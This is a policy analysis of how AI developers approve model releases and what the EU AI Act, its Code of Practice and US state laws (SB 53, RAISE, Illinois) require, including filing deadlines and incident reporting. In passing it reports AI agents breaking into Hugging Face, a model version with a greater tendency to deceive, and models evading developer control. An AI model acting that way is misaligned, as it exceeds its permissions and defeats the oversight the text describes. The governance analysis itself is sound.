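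The timing of outside review weakens these rules. Anthropic sends a report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have usually approved the report. Anthropic hopes the outside review will finish before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this later. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's report on automated research in May 2026 shows that an outside reviewer can reject a company's argument. If the reviewer does so before the decision, the approver can act on it.

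Reviewers also depend on what the developer lets them see. According to a letter about the Hugging Face break-in that the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published in September 2026, OpenAI "may have limited an independent audit of the incident". A contract can reduce this problem by specifying which systems and staff the reviewers may consult, and by letting them publish a list of anything they requested but did not receive. Anthropic's reviewers must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to publish their concerns, including any about how the company treated them.

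### Dissent and the people who voice it

NASA later recorded objections as part of the launch decision. In June 2006, its chief engineer and its head of safety declared the shuttle Discovery "no-go" because foam might break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle, as it had Columbia in 2003. They wrote their objections on the flight readiness certificate but did not try to block the launch, because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery flew safely.

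One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But unlike the officials who launched Challenger, he knew which experts disagreed and why. AI developers can easily give approvers the same information. Anyone who reviewed the evidence should be able to attach a signed objection that no manager can edit, and the approver should have to answer it in writing before the release. If years of approvals include no objections, the board should ask whether staff really agreed every time.

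People will object only if they think it is safe. In 2024, current and former staff at two leading developers complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Anthropic now promises that non-disparagement clauses in its agreements will not prevent people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses exist.

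The question became much more pressing in early October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It made this statement the morning after the researchers published a letter they had sent to its leadership, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

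The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

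Later reports added details but did not settle the dispute. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks but also for ordinary privacy, and the deletion removes evidence that might show which was the reason here.

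The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, which a competitor or a hostile government could use. But even if its account is entirely correct, colleagues who do not know what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to say less to outside evaluators.

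Existing protections may not cover staff who talk to a non-profit evaluator or a researcher at another organisation. California's SB 53 mainly protects reports made to the authorities or through internal channels. The AI Office's Code lists an absence of retaliation as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but it refers to information that staff give to "competent authorities". Developers should therefore tell staff in advance what they may share with evaluators and through which channel. A board committee could also review any plan to dismiss someone who takes part in release decisions, and hear from that person first.

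The design of an internal reporting channel also matters. Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and can choose between recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those that investigators could not substantiate. The revised procedure Anthropic published in March 2026 also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

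Meta is still developing its reporting protocol. The company promises confidentiality, optional anonymity and protection from retaliation, but all reports will ultimately reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, the two people who approve releases. An employee who thinks one of them ignored a danger would have good reason to hesitate to report it.

Rules against retaliation also need someone outside the company's hierarchy to enforce them. Barclays had a whistleblowing policy when its chief executive, Jes Staley, tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised a senior recruit. British regulators fined him £642,430 for it in 2018.

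### Would a named approver become a scapegoat?

Some critics of personal accountability argue that it lets an organisation blame one person for a collective failure. Hundreds of people shape a frontier model, and the approver may have had little control over the schedule, the budget or the quality of the tests. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how human operators get blamed when automated systems they barely control fail. A safety executive who signs a release under pressure from the chief executive could be in a similar position.

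The TSB case partly supports this objection. Abarca was the only executive whom regulators fined over the failed migration, although the bank's board had also agreed to go ahead. Fear of being singled out in this way could discourage good candidates from taking the job, or lead an approver to refuse every release that might conceivably go wrong. Refusing a release can also do harm, for instance if the model would have helped defenders find security flaws before attackers did.

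Each release decision should have a named approver, who is held responsible for what they could control. When nobody in particular is responsible, each participant can assume that someone else has dealt with the problem, and the company may still blame a junior employee afterwards. Under Britain's reasonable steps test, regulators look at how a manager acted, so an approver who questioned the testers and acted on their answers has a defence even if the model later causes harm. The company should remain liable too. British regulators fined TSB itself £48.65 million, roughly 600 times what Abarca had to pay.

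The approver also needs power that matches the responsibility. The strongest arrangement would require approval from both the chief executive, who controls the budget and the launch date, and a safety executive who runs neither research nor products. If they disagreed, the model would not be released until a board committee had heard from both. Only the board could dismiss the safety executive. The chief executive could not leave the blame to a subordinate, because both would have signed the release.

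## What must a developer submit to the European Commission, and when?

Developers of the most advanced AI models must notify the European Commission of any such model they release in the European Union. Those that have signed the Code of Practice must also give the AI Office their safety framework, and then a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. Developers can launch the model without waiting for a reply.

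### The Act and the Code

The binding duties come from three articles of the EU's AI Act. Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission of models that meet the Act's test for systemic risk. Article 53 covers general-purpose models more widely and requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which CSET lists as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model physically and digitally secure.

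Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but gives no number of days, and it doesn't mention a Model Report. The Code of Practice supplies these details. Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. CSET calls this a presumption of conformity. However, the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* warns that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

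The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list; according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it refused to sign in 2025, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI".

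Meta refused to sign the Code, but still has to notify the Commission, assess its most advanced models and report serious incidents, because those duties come from the Act. It can choose its own methods and isn't bound by the Code's deadlines, but it has to persuade the AI Office that those methods are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with those in the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

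### Which models count

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products built on these models, and it must significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Since this is hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer with 10,000 AI chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

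A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Code's chairs worried that the threshold would soon cover too many models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but that by some estimates hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or add tests based on capabilities. If the Commission leaves the threshold too low, its staff could spend much of their time on models well behind the frontier.

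For every covered model, signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, such as those to critical infrastructure or democratic processes. A company's report must cover all four risks even if its own framework doesn't.

### From notification to launch

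Suppose a company that has signed the Code learns on 1 March 2027 that a model in training will pass the threshold. It plans to launch the model in Europe on 1 June. The table shows the latest date for each step, ignoring public holidays. The Act sets the first deadline and the Code sets the others.

| Step | Rule | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it | 15 March 2027 |
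| Confirm the safety framework | Within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before launch | 12 April 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Within five business days of confirming it | 19 April 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By launch | 1 June 2027 |
| Deliver the full report if the AI Office allows a delay | Within a further 15 business days | 22 June 2027 |
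| Update the report on a leading model | At least every six months | 1 December 2027 |
| Reassess the framework | At least every 12 months after launch | 1 June 2028 |

"Confirming" a framework means obtaining the approvals the company's own rules require. The framework must set out the company's acceptance criteria and the safeguards it will need at each level of risk. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. If governments or other outsiders influence decisions to proceed, the framework must describe how.

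The framework must also name who is responsible for managing the risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these provisions and includes a detailed checklist that developers can use to check whether their approvers meet the Code's expectations for independence.

These rules give the AI Office some time before launch to study the framework, but possibly none to study the evidence. A company that confirms a new framework two weeks before launch must submit it at least a week before launch, but can submit the Model Report on launch day. Officials could object to the acceptance criteria before launch, but they might not yet know how the model had performed against them.

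A company can deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. It must still provide an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for accepting the risk and describing any developments that could affect AI risks more widely. The interim report doesn't have to include the test results, so the AI Office may have to wait about three weeks for the evidence behind the company's reasons. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra little more than a month after GPT-6 Astra, so a three-week delay can cover much of the time that a model is the company's newest.

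The deadline depends on when the company places the model on the EU market, which means first supplying it there commercially, whether or not customers pay. A company that launches in the United States first can send its Model Report later. Calling an EU launch a "preview" probably doesn't delay the deadline, because customers can already use the model.

The Act also imposes transparency duties. Signatories must finish the model's technical documentation before launch, but they send it to the AI Office only on request. Companies that build on the model should normally get the information they need within 14 days of asking, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

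### What the Model Report contains

A full Model Report has to include:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it, how people use it, which versions exist, and the principles and standing instructions it should follow
- the company's reasons for proceeding
- its analysis of the risks, with all relevant test results and an explanation of how it ran and scored the tests
- its safety and security measures and the limitations of the safety measures
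- any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or an explanation of why no independent evaluator tested the model
- its plans for developing the model over the next six months, and any discoveries that could change the risks from AI more widely, such as a much more efficient training method

The company's reasons for proceeding matter most at a release gate. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it used, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

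Unusually, the second requirement makes a company describe in advance how it might turn out to be wrong. For example, a company might accept the risk of biological misuse because its filters stop almost all dangerous requests. It could usefully specify that this justification fails if someone finds a jailbreak that works on more than 1% of those requests. The company's staff could then monitor for such a jailbreak, and the AI Office could ask about it. If the company wrote only that its safeguards might "become less effective", neither its staff nor the AI Office would know when to act.

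The report must also compare the risks with and without safeguards, which shows how much the company's case depends on them. For every relevant test, it must include at least five randomly chosen examples of what testers gave the model and how it responded. These examples help officials understand the test, but five are too few to reveal rare failures. If a model misbehaves in 5% of its responses, five examples have only a 23% chance of including a failure. The AI Office can ask for more examples.

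Most reports also depend on outside testing. The Code calls for independent evaluators to test the model unless the company has searched early and failed to find qualified ones, or the model counts as similar to one already assessed. It suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most evaluations, though as an example rather than a fixed minimum. SecureBio had about 15 between receiving access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. When testers have had less than 20 days, an approver should ask what they had to leave out.

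Signatories must send the AI Office the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published.

### When a model is similar to an earlier one

A developer doesn't have to repeat all of this work for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The Code calls such a model "similarly safe or safer". To use this route, the developer first needs a reference model that either was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or has gone through a full risk assessment, and in the latter case the AI Office must have received its Model Report. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

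The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk. First, the company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause harm. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small improvements that don't materially raise the risk. Third, the company knows of no difference in the model's design, behaviour or safeguards that is likely to make it materially more dangerous than the reference model.

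A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship almost certainly wouldn't. GPT-6.1 Astra shows why the third condition is necessary. It had a greater tendency to deceive than its predecessor, which would have been a reason to assess it in full even if it had scored no higher on any benchmark.

If a model qualifies, the company does not need independent evaluators, six-monthly updates or a published summary. It must still file a Model Report that justifies the comparison, but the report can be shorter because the company can rely on earlier assessments that remain valid. Small and medium-sized companies can also provide less detail, whether or not their models qualify.

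A company can rarely use a competitor's model as the reference, because it would need access to the model's weights and everything else required for a full assessment. A rival's hosted model therefore doesn't qualify, even if it is equally capable. The rule is weaker in requiring only that the AI Office has received the reference model's report. If officials haven't read the report, a mistake in the assessment could carry over to every model the company compares with the reference.

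If a reference model loses its status, for example because its risks turn out to be unacceptable, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### When the report has to change

A company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. This could happen if one of the conditions the company listed comes true, the model gains new tools or abilities, or people start using the model differently. Better tests may also show that the original assessment was wrong.

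The Code mentions increases in the computation a model uses to answer. Google defended the Deep Think update by saying that the mode ran on a model it had already evaluated. Under the Code, that defence would not have been enough, because Google would also have had to consider whether the extra computation made the model materially more capable and weakened its safety case.

An incident involving another developer's model can also trigger an update if the models are similar. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other signatories with comparable models had reason to check whether their own reports assumed that such a break-in was unlikely.

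If a company deliberately changes a model and the change requires an update, the company must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them. It must then send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, although it can use the same 15-day delay as at launch. Each updated report needs a date, a version number and an explanation of what changed.

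The company must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if the company will release a more capable one within a month. This last exception prevents wasted work on a model about to be replaced, but the company shouldn't keep using it to postpone an update if the replacement is delayed.

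### Reporting serious incidents

When a model contributes to serious harm, even indirectly, the time a signatory has to report it depends on what happened:

| What happened | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
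| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code allows exceptions only in exceptional circumstances. The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, and reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. A company with poor monitoring may therefore report much later than one that detects problems quickly. To limit this, the Code requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news coverage and social media.

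The initial report covers what happened, when, whom it harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. Until the company has dealt with the incident, it must send updates at least every four weeks. It then has 60 days to submit a final report that includes the root cause and any safeguards that failed. It must keep its incident records for at least five years, and its documentation of the model, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after launch.

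Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face break-in, according to coverage linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to incidents during testing.

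### Submission is not approval

Neither the Act nor the Code requires a developer to get the Commission's consent before releasing a model. The AI Office has no deadline for answering a Model Report, so a developer can't treat silence as agreement. The developer remains responsible for the decision to release, and the Commission can challenge it later.

The Commission has been able to enforce developers' duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a company to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

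The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, or have a company withdraw or recall it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could do this "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would do little about copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If it found a serious problem, it could act before the public gained access. But the developer doesn't have to wait for an evaluation before launching, so the Commission would have to know about the model early and decide to intervene. The Article 52 notification helps the Commission learn about the model early, although it contains far less than a Model Report.

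### How the Commission has begun to use its powers

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative and thinks the office now expects developers to have their documents ready. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could reveal problems that a company left out of its report.

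In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their agents' break-ins and asked whether these had affected organisations in the EU. By early December, it was still assessing the replies and was reportedly preparing formal investigations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

These requests show that the Commission asks questions beyond the companies' routine filings, but not how carefully officials read Model Reports or whether a report has ever changed a release. Outsiders can't easily judge this because confidentiality rules protect the full reports. Without revealing trade secrets, the AI Office could publish how many reports it has received, how many led to further questions and how many companies changed a model or its safeguards as a result.

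Staffing may limit how thoroughly officials can check the reports. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon ran to more than 90 pages. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes a new enforcement team of 38. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that calls for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. These three figures cover different groups of staff, so they don't show the exact shortfall.

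The AI Office's workload is also growing. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postpones many duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, until 2027 or 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Before the amendments passed, Lawfare noted that this delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

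According to the European Parliament, the Omnibus also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. National authorities still supervise these systems in some sectors. If a company sells a chatbot based on its own model, the office that receives its Model Report will often supervise the chatbot too. Officials could then compare the risks the company predicted with what happens when people use the product.

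## What do US state laws require at release?

Federal review of AI models in the United States is voluntary, so developers' legal duties at release come from state laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they don't let officials withhold approval from a model.

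### Whom California's law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company can therefore come under the law before it has anything to release. A large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates. The enacted text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

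Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving it to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, so SecureBio's early access to GPT-6.2 Astra was not a deployment. A limited release to partners who use a model for their own work probably is one, so a developer should have its public report ready by the time the first of those partners gets access.

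A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
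- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition seems to leave out cyberattacks directed by humans, a danger that most developers test for. If criminals direct a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does, because humans are supervising the model. The EU's Code of Practice covers large-scale cyberattacks whether or not humans supervise the model. It also covers harmful manipulation, which California does not list as a form of catastrophic risk. A risk assessment written only for California would therefore be too narrow for Europe.

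### What developers must publish and report

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Always, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish basic facts about a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | Before or at deployment |
| Publish summaries of the risk assessments and their results | Large frontier developers | Before or at deployment |
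| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Always |

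The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and the security of unreleased weights. It must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively within the company. California therefore requires large developers to have some kind of release gate for both internal use and public release, but lets them design it.

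The transparency report includes the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. California doesn't automatically receive more detail than the public does, so an official who doubts a summary has to seek the evidence behind it. In Europe, the AI Office receives the full evidence, while the public may see only a summary or nothing.

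Companies send summaries of the risks of using their models internally to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential. A company that starts using a powerful model internally just after sending one summary might not tell the state about the model for nearly three months, and may have released it by then.

The incident deadlines apply to a narrow set of events. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights as such only if it leads to death or injury, whereas a signatory of the EU's Code would have five days to report any theft of weights. Developers also have to report harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They have to report a model that deceives them to get around controls only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

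Constantin (2026), relying on reporting by Politico, writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without triggering any of these duties. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. In August, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, such as a model bypassing another organisation's security and compromising its confidential information.

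Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for them if they don't.

### Disclosure without a safety standard

If a company promises in its framework not to deploy a model whose filters miss more than 1% of dangerous biological requests, it breaks SB 53 by launching one with a 3% miss rate. A rival whose framework allows a miss rate of up to 10% could lawfully launch the same model with the same filters. Neither company needs permission to launch, and SB 53 gives the state no power to stop them.

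An approver therefore has to ask whether the model is safe enough and whether the framework permits its release. A careless answer to the second question can now lead to a fine. But the law can also penalise a company that made a stricter promise and not a rival that promised less.

The rule on amendments creates another weakness. A large developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification. It could apparently relax a safeguard, launch a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later. Until then, outsiders would compare the release with a framework that no longer applied. A company that wants people to trust its release gate should publish the change before the launch.

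California considered stronger rules than it enacted. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments to SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but SB 53 as enacted doesn't require audits.

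AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace is a good argument against writing a passing score for jailbreak tests into a statute, since the test might be obsolete within a year, but a weaker argument against having an agency set standards it can revise or requiring an independent check of the company's results.

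### Leading models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. By that account, most of the year's new Claude models are not frontier models under SB 53, which is a potentially large gap in the law's coverage.

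Whether this is right depends on which training is counted. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.2 × 10^26. If Kaplan had counted only the first run, many Claude models might still have qualified. But in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes the later training. Counting as the law does therefore doesn't appear to bring those models over the threshold.

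A developer can distill a model by training it on a stronger model's outputs, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether the stronger model's computing counts towards the new model's total. If it doesn't count, a company could use 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model it keeps to itself, then release a distilled version that took only 5 × 10^25 without having to publish a transparency report for it.

Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models may well exceed it. If they do, Anthropic would need a framework and would have to publish transparency reports for those models. It could keep publishing system cards for its other models, but SB 53 would not require it to.

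California only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. Its whistleblower rules are broader and protect risk staff at a frontier developer who report catastrophic danger from any of the developer's general-purpose models. The law could therefore protect an employee who warns the state about a model whose incidents the company doesn't have to report.

More efficient training will probably widen the gap. Nesov guesses that recent improvements let a developer reach the same result with about a third as much computation. A model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations to train would then take about 10^26, and any further improvement would bring an equally dangerous model below the threshold.

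Legislators chose computing power because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while a capability test needs a model to test. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider how simple a definition is, how early developers can tell whether it covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department can only recommend changes, so the gap will remain until the Legislature acts.

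One possible replacement for a count of training operations is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies use it to set limits on their own progress. Unlike a count of operations, loss would reflect more efficient training. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

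A lower threshold would be simpler. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AB 1, a bill introduced in California on 7 December that would lower the state's computing threshold to 10^25, the same as the EU's. The chairs of the EU's Code feared that this figure would soon cover hundreds of models. California's revenue test partly addresses this concern, because it can limit the heaviest duties to large companies even if many more models pass the threshold. But a small company with a very capable model would still have only light duties.

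### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the ban and brought the act much closer to SB 53.

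New York also adopted California's threshold of 10^26 operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so its law has the same gap in coverage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. New York is stricter than California about incidents, requiring developers to report them within 72 hours of determining that they occurred.

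The biggest difference may be that New York will have a dedicated regulator. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The office could use this power to demand more detail in frameworks and filings, which would make New York's requirements tougher without a new statute.

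Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
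| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| State approval before release | No | No | No |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that developers will have to make disclosures to the state and protect whistleblowers a year before the main duties begin.

The audits check only whether companies comply with their own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with weak standards could pass easily. They will also usually come after the release. If a company skips a required test in January and the auditor finds out in December, the company may already have replaced the model. The prospect of an audit could still make the company less likely to skip the test, because staff would know that an auditor will later ask for the evidence.

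Dougherty (2026) reports that legislators estimated the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market. Few developers would want to give up that market or build separate models for it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the states have created "essentially a national framework". If so, a badly chosen definition in California law now has effects nationwide.

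### California's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. It argues that policymakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence policymakers need. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the results, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

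The study identifies several early choices that will shape the law's effect, including which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. It concludes that SB 53 is a critical first step but should not be the last. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

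So far, the law relies more on trusting developers than on checking what they report. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model or inspect a company's records. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that could help with verification. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

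California doesn't appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the state brought its November suit against OpenAI under other laws. Outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised summaries until 2027. The lack of penalties could mean that companies are complying, the duties are easy to meet, or officials can't see the violations.

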